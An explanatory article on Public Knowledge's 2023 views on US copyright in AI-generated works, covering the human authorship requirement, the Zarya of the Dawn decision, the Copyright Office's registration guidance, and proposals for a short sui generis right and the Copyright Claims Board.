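# Public Knowledge on copyright in AI-generated works and human authorship

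## The human authorship rule and the Copyright Office's first AI decisions, to March 2023

Public Knowledge is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on copyright, telecommunications and internet law. In 2023 it published its views on whether US copyright can cover material that people make with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a user's input. Public Knowledge's *Mission Statement* commits the group to "balanced copyright" and to opposing policies that would shrink the public domain (material not under copyright, which anyone may copy or adapt) or limit fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of protected works. The group has also been wary of new copyright legislation for AI. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia and Rose (2023) told the US Copyright Office that existing law can generally handle the challenges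 of generative AI, and that "more copyright" would not cure creative workers' economic insecurity.

Most of the existing law on who counts as an author is far older than the software.

### What copyright requires and what registration adds

The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* explains that U.S. copyright protects an original work of authorship as soon as the author fixes it in a tangible form, without any paperwork. A work is original if a human author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Titles, short phrases and bare lists of ingredients are not creative enough to qualify, and copyright does not cover ideas or methods, however creative they are. Fixing a work means capturing it in a medium stable enough for others to perceive or reproduce it, such as paper or a recording. A picture that an AI system saves to a file is fixed, and it may look as creative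 as a painter's work, but it is harder to establish whether it has an author.

The copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. For an individual's work, those rights normally last for the author's life plus seventy years. Companies can own copyright too, and the law treats an employer as the author of what its employees create as part of their jobs, though people still create the work.

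Registration, the Copyright Office's formal recording of a copyright claim, is optional, but the owner of a US work cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered or refused the claim. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, a registration made before publication, or within five years after it, also serves as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. An owner who registers before the infringement starts, or within three months of publication, can ask for attorneys' fees and for statutory damages, which do not require proof of actual loss.

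Copyright owners generally need a decision from the Office before they can sue for infringement, so the Office is often the first body to rule on whether a work, or some part of it, meets the legal conditions for copyright. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that applicants can challenge a refusal in court, and that courts sometimes give weight to the Office's expertise but need not adopt its reading of the statute.

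### Where the human authorship requirement comes from

The human authorship requirement is the US rule that copyright protects only expression created by a human being. The Constitution's Copyright Clause lets Congress secure exclusive rights to "Authors" in their "Writings" for limited times, and the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", but neither defines an author. Courts and the Copyright Office have had to work out the meaning in cases the drafters did not anticipate.

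The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, sued the printing company for copying his portrait of the writer Oscar Wilde. The company argued that Congress had no constitutional power to give photographers the rights of authors, because a photograph merely reproduces what is in front of the lens. On 17 March 1884 the Court ruled for Sarony because the photograph expressed his own conception, even though a machine recorded it. According to the findings in his favor, which the website Oscar Wilde in America reproduces, he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

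The *Burrow-Giles* opinion describes an author as the person to whom a work owes its origin, and as the "master mind" who actually formed the picture. The justices also suggested that copyright might not cover a "merely mechanical" process with no novelty, invention or originality from a person. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Issues Opinion Letter on Copyright in AI-Generated Images* (2023) recounts how this passage became important again in 2023. An artist who works with AI can therefore cite the case to argue that using a machine does not forfeit authorship, while an opponent can cite it to argue that someone has to have shaped the picture.

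The Supreme Court settled a separate question, how much creativity the author must supply, in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* in 1991. A telephone company claimed copyright in its white pages, an alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers. The Court held that originality requires independent creation plus "at least some minimal degree of creativity" (quoted in Wiki Law School's *Copyright Law/The Subject Matter of Copyright*), and that the list lacked that creativity. Most human work meets this very low standard. The Court also rejected the idea that hard work alone earns copyright, so the company's effort in compiling the directory did not help its claim.

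Two later cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dealt with creators who were not human. The better known is *Naruto v. Slater*. In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia took pictures of himself with a camera that the wildlife photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them in a book, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued him in the monkey's name. The appeals court rejected the claim on 23 April 2018. The judges accepted that Naruto had alleged an injury that federal courts can hear, according to the summary in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Naruto v. Slater*. But they held that an animal "lacks statutory standing under the Copyright Act", a line from Judge Carlos Bea's opinion quoted in ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*, meaning that Congress had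 not given animals a right to sue. The court relied on the Act's references to an author's children, widow and widower, which points toward human authorship. People often cite the decision as a holding that only humans can be authors, but the court did not have to decide who, if anyone, had authored the photographs.

The other case, from 1997, attracted less attention but is a closer analogy to AI. It concerned a book whose publishers said its words came from spiritual beings. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright could cover people's creative selection and arrangement of the revelations, but not the revelations themselves. The Copyright Office made much the same distinction in its first decision on a comic book with AI images.

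In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights (the head of the Office), wrote that the crucial question for works made with computers was whether a person had essentially authored the work and used the computer only as "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and carried out the traditional elements of authorship. By those elements he meant literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) quotes him and Barbara Ringer, a later Register, who added that the Office could not refuse a work just because its maker had used a computer. The Office put Kaminstein's question into its manual of practice, the *Compendium*, and examiners were still applying it when the first generative AI cases arrived.

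### *Zarya of the Dawn*

Stephen Thaler's early case was easy under Kaminstein's test, because he told the Office that a machine had made his picture autonomously. The Office issued its final refusal in February 2022, and he sued. *Zarya of the Dawn* was harder, because a person had plainly contributed a lot to it.

Kris Kashtanova, an artist who uses they/them pronouns, made an 18-page comic book about Zarya, a non-binary character who travels between worlds. Kashtanova wrote the text without AI and made the pictures with Midjourney, a service that generates images from prompts, which are instructions usually given in words. Midjourney produces four images for each prompt. The user can then ask for four more, supply other pictures as models, or reword the prompt. Kashtanova said they used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts and hundreds of rounds of revision, then cropped the chosen images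 and arranged them into panels.

*A New Dawn for Copyright?*, by the law firm Manatt, reports that the Office registered the comic on 15 September 2022, the day Kashtanova applied. The application named Kashtanova as the author, excluded nothing from the claim and did not mention AI. Kashtanova then announced the registration on Instagram and said they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the work. Office staff, who learned about Midjourney from social media posts and press coverage, disagreed. On 28 October 2022, the staff wrote that the Office intended to cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show that the comic was the product of human authorship.

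In reply, Kashtanova's lawyer mainly argued that Midjourney had served only as a tool, so Kashtanova was the author of everything in the comic. As a fallback, the lawyer argued that Kashtanova had at least written the text and had selected and arranged the words and pictures. While the Office was considering this reply, its new public records system briefly listed the registration as cancelled. The Office explained that this was apparently a system error and that it had not yet decided, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023). Accounts that put the cancellation in January 2023 are therefore wrong.

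In a letter of 21 February 2023, the Office accepted the fallback argument and rejected the main one. It cancelled the original registration and replaced it with a narrower one. The new registration covers the text and, as Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”* records, the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and the AI artwork. It does not cover the individual images.

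The Office left them out because of how it understood Midjourney to work. The software breaks a prompt into small pieces called tokens, which it can compare with its training data. It begins each picture with a field of random visual noise, like television static, and refines the noise until a recognizable image appears. On this account, a prompt influences the picture but doesn't dictate it. IPwars' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) reproduces the central passage, in which the Office found a "significant distance" between what a user may direct Midjourney to create and what it produces. The Office considered that distance too great for the user to be the "master mind" that *Burrow-Giles* requires. Sarony decided where the light fell on Wilde, and an illustrator working in Photoshop chooses which part of the image to change, which tool to use and what change to make. The Office thought a Midjourney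 user had no comparable control over the first image or any later one.

The Office decided that Kashtanova's many rounds of prompting did not make them the author of the images. It took the long search as a sign that Kashtanova could not predict what Midjourney would return, and compared them to a client who gives general directions to a hired artist. Such a client does not become the author of the drawing by being demanding or sending back many drafts.

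Kashtanova had argued that their contribution easily met the "modicum of creativity" in *Feist*. IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) made a similar argument after the decision and said the Office had used the wrong legal standard. The two sides were partly answering different questions, because *Feist* is about how much creativity a work needs and *Burrow-Giles* is about whose creativity is in it. The text of a prompt can be creative enough for copyright without the person who typed it having made the expressive choices in the picture.

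The Office's emphasis on prediction is easier to attack. The law firm Morrison Foerster objected in *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* that control and prediction are different things. Jackson Pollock could not have predicted exactly what shapes his paint would make on the canvas, yet nobody doubts that he was the author of his paintings. This objection seems right, and a rule that denied copyright to every artist who welcomes accidents would be bad. But it does not answer the Office's other point. Pollock's own movements put the paint on the canvas, whereas Midjourney's software filled in the details that Kashtanova's prompts left open. It is fair to ask how much that difference should matter when a user has guided the software through hundreds of revisions, and the letter addresses this only briefly.

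Kashtanova also relied on changes they had made to some images in Photoshop. The Office examined one image in which Kashtanova had reworked Zarya's mouth and lips, and found the edits "minor and imperceptible" (quoted in JD Supra). It reached no conclusion on a second image because it did not have the unedited version and could not tell what Kashtanova had added. The Office said it would register AI images that a person had revised substantially enough, so Kashtanova's claim based on the edits failed partly for lack of evidence.

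The narrower registration gives Kashtanova a good claim against someone who reprints the comic, but a poor one against someone who copies a single picture of Zarya onto a poster. If the Office is right, that picture may be in the public domain. Authors Alliance thought this could benefit other creators by giving them a large new stock of free material, but also reported the fear that it would compete with work by human authors. It added that AI companies could still restrict the use of outputs (the material their systems produce) through contracts or digital locks, regardless of copyright law.

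Kashtanova criticized parts of the Copyright Office's letter but called it a "great day" for people creating with AI tools, and Midjourney's general counsel called it "a great victory", according to Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023). The letter, which could not bind a court, relied only on the facts Kashtanova supplied about Midjourney, and the Office allowed that other AI products might work differently.

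### The registration guidance of 16 March 2023

By this time, other applicants were naming an AI system as author or co-author, or leaving it off the form but thanking it in the acknowledgments. Three weeks after the *Zarya* letter, the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) issued a statement of policy, effective 16 March, explaining how it would treat all such claims.

In the guidance, the Office starts from Kaminstein's question and asks, case by case, whether a person or a machine conceived and executed the work's expressive elements. When a user supplies only a prompt and the system returns a complex text, image or piece of music, the Office concludes that the machine did. It wrote that prompts work "more like instructions to a commissioned artist", because they identify what the user wants to see and the system determines how to carry that out. In the Office's example, a user who asks for a poem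 about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect a recognizable poem on that subject in roughly that style. But the software determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, which are what copyright in a poem protects. This reasoning follows the *Zarya* letter but relies less on prediction and more on who makes the expressive choices, which makes it less vulnerable to the Pollock objection.

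A work can contain AI material and still qualify for copyright. A person may select or arrange the outputs creatively enough for the whole to count as an original work, as Kashtanova did, or may modify an output so heavily that the modifications themselves qualify. Either way, copyright covers the human part and does not change the status of the AI material. The Office was also careful not to condemn tools in general, and cited Photoshop and guitar pedals as tools whose users are still authors. Each case depends on how much creative control the person had over the expression.

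Applicants have a duty to disclose AI-generated content and to explain briefly what the human author contributed. The *Zarya* application had done neither. On the Office's standard form, the applicant limits the claim as follows:

- The "Author Created" field describes only the human contribution, such as text that a person wrote, or the selection, coordination and arrangement of human and AI material.
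- The "Material Excluded" heading, under "Limitation of the Claim", carries a short description of any AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis*, the legal term for too small to matter.
- The "Note to CO" field is available for further explanation.

Applicants should not list an AI system, or the company that provides it, as an author just because they used the system. An applicant who is unsure how to fill out the form can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will follow up. Sometimes it will find that using an AI tool raises no question about authorship and that the applicant does not need to exclude anything from the claim.

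The duty also covers pending applications and existing registrations. Applicants who omitted AI material should contact the Office so that staff can add a note to the file. Those who have already registered should file a supplementary registration, which corrects the public record and excludes the AI content. Owners who leave the record uncorrected risk having their registration cancelled. A judge in an infringement suit can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the claim had it known the truth.

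In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office reported that it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with each registration covering the human author's contribution.

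## What Public Knowledge said in 2023 about who is the author

After issuing its guidance, the Copyright Office held a series of public listening sessions on AI. Public Knowledge took part in the session on audiovisual works, such as films and video games, on 17 May 2023. In *Opening Remarks*, the group's legal director, John Bergmayer (2023), told the Office that his view of many generative AI tools had changed after he used them and saw what more talented people had done with them. He had expected "low-quality regurgitations and remixes of existing work", and had assumed that copyright should not apply without human involvement in creating specific works.

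### Bergmayer's remarks, May 2023

Bergmayer had changed his opinion of the tools. He said artists had found ways to make interesting works with AI, and that "those creators deserve copyright protection for their work." He did not argue that copyright should cover a picture that no person had shaped, or say how much of each work it should cover. Three months earlier, the Office had registered Kashtanova's text and arrangement in *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the individual pictures. Bergmayer did not mention that case, and his sentence could describe either a similarly narrow copyright or a copyright in every picture.

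Bergmayer was more definite that any rights belong to the people who use the tools, not to the companies that build them. He argued that Midjourney and OpenAI have no intellectual property rights in what their users make, just as Adobe does not own what people make with Photoshop or Illustrator. The comparison is a good argument against ownership by the toolmaker, but it does not prove that the user owns the output, because it is possible that nobody does. The Office had already distinguished Midjourney from Photoshop in the *Zarya* letter. Bergmayer's wording allows for the possibility that the output has no owner, since he said only that users own "any rights".

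He added that terms and conditions cannot change who the legal author of a work is. A company therefore cannot become the author of its users' pictures through its terms of service. By the same logic, a clause that gives users all rights in their outputs cannot create a copyright where there was no human author. US law does let a signed agreement make the commissioning party the legal author of some commissioned works, including parts of a film, but Midjourney does not commission the pictures people make with it for their own projects.

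A contract can change ownership more easily than authorship, because an author can sign a copyright over to someone else. Ownership also depends on employment. In *AI and Copyright*, the screenwriter John August (2023), who spoke at the same session for the Writers Guild of America West, pointed out that writers working under the guild's agreement create works for hire and do not own the copyrights. If one of them uses an AI tool to draft a scene, any copyright in the writer's contribution goes to the employer. Bergmayer's rule that users own the rights therefore needs an exception for people who use the tools for their jobs.

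Bergmayer also said that one user of an AI tool cannot stop others from using it in a similar way, just as a photographer cannot stop another photographer from taking a picture of the same subject. Beyond that, he thought the extent of users' rights would depend on the facts of each case and was hard to analyze in the abstract. He opposed giving anyone ownership of a general style. For outputs that resemble a work in the training data, he thought the existing infringement test, whether the two works are "substantially similar", was enough.

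### The Copyright Office's August 2023 inquiry

Other speakers at the session doubted that creators could comply with the March guidance. According to Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Hosts Listening Session on Copyright in AI-Generated Audiovisual Works* (2023), the Motion Picture Association's representative said that generative AI is often one component of ordinary editing and production tools. The representative argued that minor uses should not deprive parts of a film of copyright or trigger a duty to disclose. The game platform Roblox similarly worried that developers would have to disclaim particular lines of code among thousands. A game developer and professor predicted that AI would become so common in consumer software that it would be "impossible to be able to disclose AI usage".

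On 30 August 2023 the Office asked the public for written comments. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), the notice that opened the inquiry, it wrote that "the law is clear" that US copyright is limited to works of human authorship. It was less sure where to draw the line between human creation and AI-generated content. Four of its 34 numbered questions concerned copyrightability:

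- Question 18 asked whether a person using a generative AI system should ever count as the author of what it produces, and which factors matter. The Office gave two examples of possible factors, selecting the system's training material and entering a series of prompts.
- Question 19 asked whether Congress needs to revise the Copyright Act to clarify the human authorship requirement, or to add standards for content that includes AI-generated material.
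- Question 20 asked whether legal protection for AI-generated material is desirable as policy, and if so whether it should take the form of copyright or a separate right.
- Question 21 asked whether the Constitution permits copyright in AI-generated material.

Public Knowledge answered the first three questions, but not the constitutional one, in its comments of 30 October. Its policy counsel Nicholas Garcia and senior policy counsel Meredith Rose signed the comments.

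### Agreement at the extremes

In response to question 18, Garcia and Rose wrote that the question of how much human involvement a work needs has "a clear doctrinal answer, and an unworkable practical answer". They saw unusual agreement that copyright does not cover a work AI makes entirely, with minimal human input, but does cover a person's work when the AI assistance is minimal or insubstantial. Most cases fall between these extremes, and for those they found "no clear answer in doctrine or practice".

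This describes the problem fairly, but it does not fully answer the Office's question. Garcia and Rose did not say whether writing a long series of prompts or selecting the training material can make someone an author. They also did not propose factors an examiner could use to decide.

They did take a position on the March guidance. As they summarized it, the Office leaves any AI-generated elements of a work unprotected. They called this "doctrinally sound", but said it raises "endless enforcement questions". To apply the rule, an examiner has to know which elements the software generated, and Garcia and Rose pointed out that artists had been using such software for years:

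- David Bowie used a custom program called the Verbasizer to generate song lyrics as early as 1995.
- Filmmakers have used the Massive software suite since 2003 to generate large battle scenes.
- Musicians use Vocaloid, a voice synthesizer so popular that its cartoon avatar has gone on world tours every year since 2014.
- Adaptiverb, on sale since 2016, uses machine learning to shape a sound's reverberation.

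Some of these examples are weak. The U.S. Copyright Office's notice used "AI" only for technologies that employ machine learning, whereas the Verbasizer shuffled words that Bowie had typed in. Massive is a better example. If its digital soldiers count as AI-generated, a studio might have to exclude them from its claim while keeping the armor and camera moves that people designed, and someone would have to separate the two. The Office wrote in 2025 that a film with AI-generated effects is still copyrightable as a whole, even if the effects alone are not. That protects a studio against copying of the whole film but may not help if someone copies a single effect.

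### The proposal that applicants "show their work"

In response to question 19, Garcia and Rose told the Office that the Copyright Act and existing cases "clearly and sufficiently delineate the need for human authorship", and they saw no need to rewrite the rule. But the law states the rule in the abstract, which leaves room to argue about how to implement it. Of the possible ways to do so, they favored making applicants "show their work" by keeping records of how they created it.

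This would demand much more than the March guidance, under which applicants briefly describe the human contribution. An examiner who had records of the process could check that description. Garcia and Rose gave the example of Procreate, a drawing app that records a video of the artist's process by default. They considered this option the most appropriate, but acknowledged that creative software varies so much that the requirement "may be beyond the technical reach of many applicants at this time".

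Garcia and Rose left several details open, including whether every applicant would have to keep records or only those who use AI, and what would happen to applicants without records. Missing records would not by themselves destroy a copyright, but the Copyright Office could refuse registration, and the owner would then lose the advantages that registration brings in court. Large studios could absorb the cost of keeping records more easily than freelancers. Garcia and Rose saw lighter documentation as one possible benefit of a separate, short-term right.

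An invented example shows how much the records could settle. An illustrator draws a lighthouse in pencil, with a woman on the steps and a dog beside her. She uploads the sketch to an image generator and asks for an oil painting in stormy light, then rewords the prompt sixty times before getting a version she likes. She then repaints the woman's face and coat by hand. She has kept the dated sketch, a log of every prompt and output, and a video of the repainting.

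The sketch is the easiest part to assess because an examiner can compare it with the output. The U.S. Copyright Office has registered a picture made in a similar way, Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma*, which began as a drawing that the artist gave to an AI system with a prompt. The Office says the registration covers only the human drawing that is "clearly perceptible" in the final image and separable from the AI's additions. On that approach, the illustrator could claim her arrangement of the lighthouse, woman and dog if it remained intact, but not the waves that the software added. If the software redrew the dog in a different pose, the examiner could see the change in the records but would still have to decide whether enough of the illustrator's drawing remained.

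A user's prompt log would prove what she asked for, how long she worked and how much the software supplied without being asked, but people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether she is the author of the result. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office during its inquiry that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until something good comes up. Public Knowledge did not take a side in its comments. In 2025, the Office reached a conclusion closer to the guild's.

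The video would be most useful for the repainting. The examiner could compare the face and coat before and after and see exactly what the illustrator had painted, which wasn't possible with one of the retouched images in *Zarya*. The examiner would still have to judge whether those changes are creative enough, though *Feist* requires only a little creativity.

The records would therefore be good evidence of who did what, but many hard cases depend on how much each contribution should count. An applicant could also abuse the records by generating a picture with AI, tracing it by hand on camera and submitting the video as proof that the composition was her own.

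### How the May and October statements fit together

Bergmayer said that creators who use AI deserve copyright protection for "their work", while Garcia and Rose accepted that the AI-generated elements of a work get none. These statements are compatible if Bergmayer meant the creator's own contribution. If he meant the entire output, the October comments are narrower. It is unclear from his remarks which he meant. Garcia and Rose described generative AI, in the hands of individual creators, as "a tool like any other", which is close to his Photoshop comparison. But they did not discuss whether toolmakers can own outputs or whether terms of service can change authorship, so Bergmayer's remarks are the source for the group's position on those two points.

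The October comments are stronger evidence of that position than Bergmayer's speech. The Office had asked commenters to say whether they were writing personally or for an organization, and Public Knowledge presents *USCO AI and Copyright Comments* as its own filing. Bergmayer often spoke in the first person, but the group published his speech as *Opening Remarks at the “Copyright and Artificial Intelligence” Listening Session* and identified him there as its legal director. It is reasonable to attribute his legal claims to Public Knowledge, but not his account of how his view of the tools changed.

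He also offered his "personal support" to the Writers Guild, which was then on strike, partly over AI. By October the group was speaking favorably of the guild in its own name. Garcia and Rose cited the strike as a useful example of how workers can influence an industry's use of AI by negotiating contract terms that set limits for both studios and writers.

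## What Public Knowledge said in 2023 about protection and the public domain

In answering question 20, on whether the law should protect AI-generated material, Garcia and Rose called the protection of work made with generative AI "a conundrum" rather than giving a simple yes or no. Much of their answer is about the market in which artists sell their work.

### The labor-market argument

Garcia and Rose began by arguing that the market for creative work tends toward monopsony, in which a few large buyers face many sellers and can hold prices down. They cited the federal case that in 2022 stopped the owner of Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, another of the biggest US book publishers. Creative workers also have higher unemployment and lower incomes than average. Many novelists and musicians are independent contractors by default, with "no ability to organize or collectively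 bargain."

AI gives the buyers in this market a cheap substitute for some of what the workers sell. Garcia and Rose noted that companies had begun using AI tools instead of artists to make video game assets and book covers. They expected large buyers to benefit most in the short to medium term. A record label or publisher could add large amounts of low-cost work to an already crowded market, or invest in low-risk projects such as "new" music from dead artists and cheap scripts for sequels.

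As evidence, Public Knowledge noted that major trade organizations had been unusually mild about AI at the Copyright Office's public sessions, while independent creators had repeatedly warned about it. This is a fair sign of who expected to gain, but weaker evidence of who will. Public Knowledge also cited the "final" Beatles song, which is a poor example because it used AI to recover John Lennon's voice from an old recording, not to generate a new performance.

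Public Knowledge concluded from this that any regulation of the market must ensure that creative workers get most of the productivity gains. It feared that employers would otherwise keep those gains, and cited the Economic Policy Institute's finding that US productivity had grown 3.5 times as much as typical workers' pay since 1979.

The same rule has to cover both artists and the people who buy their work. If AI-generated elements get no protection, an illustrator who uses AI skillfully may be unable to stop a company from copying much of her picture. But protecting those elements lets a publisher own a cover it generated instead of hiring her. Copyright protection depends on how someone made a work, and the law has no test for whether an artist lost a commission because of it.

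Garcia and Rose considered registration an important tool but wrote that it "cannot carry all the weight" of AI policy. They asked Congress and the Copyright Office to look at registration rules and "alternative non-copyright systems" together, rather than rely on legal doctrine alone. They wrote that copyright has never been able to secure a living wage for most creators, and they recommended competition policy, labor law and a stronger social safety net for the wider economic problem.

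Denying copyright to AI-generated works also would not by itself stop companies from flooding some markets with them, because companies can do that with material nobody owns. Catanzaro, writing in a New York University law journal, argues that as the cost of automated production approaches zero, the resulting oversupply becomes a perfect substitute for human art. This holds for background music or stock pictures, but "perfect" is too strong for readers who care who wrote a novel.

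### The short right

Asked in question 20.1 what form protection should take, Garcia and Rose wrote that it was "worth exploring" a sui generis right for "GAI-enabled work", separate from copyright and with its own length and limits. Registration might be faster and cheaper than for copyright, and applicants might not have to document as much about which parts came from AI. In exchange, protection would ideally last only 5 or 10 years from publication, perhaps with an option to renew. Owners could bring claims to the Copyright Claims Board for limited damages.

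Public Knowledge thought such a system could also suit many creators who do not use AI. It said copyright defaults to the maximum, giving every creator sweeping rights and penalties that outlast the creator's life, whether or not the creator wants them. Someone who sells a seasonal greeting card may only need to stop others from copying it for a few years, at low cost.

To see how much the term matters, suppose the illustrator with the lighthouse picture publishes it on 1 June 2027 and dies in 2067. Copyright terms run to the end of the calendar year. The renewal dates below assume a single renewal for the same number of years, which Garcia and Rose left open.

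| Regime | When anyone may copy the picture | With one renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copyright | 1 January 2138 | Not applicable |
| Short right of 10 years | June 2037 | June 2047 |
| Short right of 5 years | June 2032 | June 2037 |
| Public domain | At once | Not applicable |

Under current law, the first and last rows both apply to her picture. She has copyright until the end of 2137 in the face and coat she repainted and in whatever survives of her drawing, but anyone may copy the waves the software added. The short right might cover the whole picture, so that she and the Office would not have to divide it up, though Garcia and Rose did not say this outright. They also did not say whether a picture made from a single prompt would qualify, or what would protect a work before publication.

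Most importantly, Public Knowledge did not say whether the illustrator would have to give up her ordinary copyright to get the short right. If she would, her own drawing and painting would become free to copy about a century earlier than under current law. If she could hold both, the public would gain nothing and would have to wait 5 or 10 years to copy the waves freely.

### The Copyright Claims Board

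The Board is a small-claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office. It opened in June 2022 and has three officers, who hear cases online. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026), it can award at most $30,000 in a case and cannot order anyone to stop copying, although it can record a party's agreement to stop. Filing costs $40, plus $60 if the case goes ahead. The person accused has sixty days to opt out. If they do, the claimant must either drop the matter or go to federal court.

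By the end of 2025, about two-thirds of claimants were individuals representing themselves, the kind of claimant Garcia and Rose had in mind. The average award was $3,598.58 and the largest was $11,000. But the Board had issued only 43 final determinations on more than 1,700 claims. In *Coalition Raises Concerns About the Effectiveness of the Copyright Claims Board*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, a group of organizations complained that two years of payouts came to about $75,000, against a budget of about $5.4 million. The U.S. Copyright Office answered such criticism by pointing to the 136 settlements it knew of and to the value of giving people a practical way to enforce their rights.

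The Board could not hear claims under a new right unless Congress extended its powers, and the Office has been cautious about extensions. In 2026 the Office declined to recommend that the Board hear claims over the removal of copyright management information, such as an artist's credit line. The Board has to follow court precedent, and the Office thought there was too little of it on those claims, while a new right for AI-enabled work would have no precedent at first.

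### The case for leaving machine output unowned

Public Knowledge did not mention the public domain in its answers to questions 20 and 20.1. Other critics of copyright expansion argued that machine output belongs there.

The simplest argument against copyright in AI-generated works is about incentives. US copyright exists to encourage people to create. Techdirt's *US Copyright Office Gets It Right (Again)*, written after the Office refused to register Thaler's picture in 2022, points out that an AI system needs no encouragement because it generates whenever someone tells it to. The companies that build the systems might need some, but Creative Commons' *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023) argues that copyright in their code is already enough.

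Whether users need copyright is a harder question. Tang, Karanicolas and colleagues (2023), in *Initial Comments in Response to August 30, 2023 Notice of Inquiry*, argued that AI users spend so little time and money on each work that they can compete with imitators without legal protection. They added that people had produced enormous amounts of AI material while the Office was refusing to protect it. This is good evidence that people will keep making AI images without copyright, but it is less persuasive about a project like *Zarya of the Dawn*, which took hundreds of rounds of revision. For such projects, Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, would protect the person's own edits, arrangements and additions and treat the machine's part as if it had always been in the public domain. He argues that copyright in the combined work would let someone with a minor contribution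 privatize the rest.

Another argument concerns later creators. Tang and colleagues wrote that unowned output gives everyone more to build on and comment on, while a monopoly for whoever typed the prompt would hinder later creators. Elmahjub warns of billions of works whose ownership nobody can determine. Creative Commons similarly wants generative AI to benefit "the commons", but it would still protect works with significant human creative input.

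The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow published *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain* on Pluralistic in August 2023, during the Hollywood writers' strike and a week after a federal judge upheld the refusal to register copyright in Thaler's picture. Studios would love to stop paying writers, he wrote, but they love owning copyrights even more. If anyone can copy, sell and make sequels to a film made entirely by software, a studio that wants to own its films has to keep hiring people.

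Doctorow is probably right about a film that no person has shaped, but studios have an easier option than making one. Under the Office's March 2023 guidance, a studio can hire one writer to rework a machine's draft and claim copyright in the writer's contribution and in any creative selection and arrangement of the rest. That gives it a reason to employ some people, though not necessarily as many as before or on good terms. The leverage is also weak for a product that nobody would bother to copy, such as an advertisement that runs for two weeks.

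### How much of this Public Knowledge accepts

Garcia and Rose agree with these writers that a work made entirely by AI gets no copyright. Their view of the market is also much the same as Doctorow's. He compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, because the few big buyers will take the new rights by contract. Garcia and Rose say more mildly that "more copyright" will not fix creators' economic insecurity.

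Garcia and Rose only hinted at his point about hiring. If registration is a tool for steering the gains from AI toward workers, an obvious use is to deny it to companies that replace workers, but they never proposed this. They also did not address incentives for AI developers, although question 20 was directly about them.

If the short right covered the machine-made parts of a work, however, later creators would have less free material, because someone would own for 5 or 10 years what anyone can use today. Elmahjub rejects even "thin" rights of this kind. He argues that anyone who proposes one has conceded that the material lacks human authorship, and should have to show that the market is failing without the right. Garcia and Rose described a market failure, but it was an imbalance of power between buyers and workers. They worried about too much cheap AI work, which makes a new incentive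 to produce it hard to justify.

Their better justification is that copyright is expensive for small creators to use, and a simple, weak right might serve them better. That reason would be just as good if generative AI did not exist.

### Consistency with the group's other positions

Garcia and Rose thought existing copyright law could generally handle generative AI. In the same comments, they called it a mistake to pass new copyright legislation to fix larger economic problems or to make the law less permissive of learning, sharing and fair use. Public Knowledge had taken the same position a month earlier in an article titled "Generative AI is Disruptive, But More Copyright Isn't the Answer". Hurst Associates recommended that article in a blog post, *Article* (2023).

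A sui generis right is not copyright, so Public Knowledge did not flatly contradict itself. But Garcia and Rose also cited with approval the Office's 2022 recommendation against special rights for news publishers, and concluded that expanding copyright necessarily limits fair use and free expression. Like a sui generis right for AI-enabled work, the news right was an addition to ordinary copyright, and the European Union's version lasts only two years. If a short, separate right was a bad idea for news publishers, Public Knowledge would need to explain why one is worth exploring for AI-enabled work. In 2025, the Office rejected a sui generis right for AI material.

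The group's opposition to owning artistic style is easier to reconcile with the proposal. A short-term right could forbid copying a particular picture while leaving everyone free to imitate its style. The law would also have to protect a user who gets a similar picture by chance from a similar prompt. Garcia and Rose addressed this problem in a different setting when they wrote that nobody should be liable if an AI-generated face happens to resemble an unknown person.

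The reliance on the Claims Board is surprising because Public Knowledge opposed the bill that created it. In 2019 the group warned that awards of up to $30,000, with no meaningful right of appeal, could bankrupt individual artists. It also predicted that sophisticated defendants would opt out, leaving only the least sophisticated ones. Rose herself was the group's spokesperson against the bill. In *CASE Act Comments* (2021), Public Knowledge and four others argued that the Board should not hear claims involving new technologies.

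Public Knowledge had never opposed the idea of a small-claims court. In another 2019 article, it called the idea "a good goal" and proposed a version that both sides would have to opt into, with caps of $5,000 per infringement and $10,000 per case. The Board's awards have mostly stayed within those limits. Its early awards also give some support to the group's worry about people who ignore a notice, averaging $4,360.53 when the accused person defaulted and $2,392.17 when the person contested the claim. A version of the short right that used the group's 2019 rules would answer most of its old objections, but the 2023 comments do not mention them.

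### Independent artists or large buyers?

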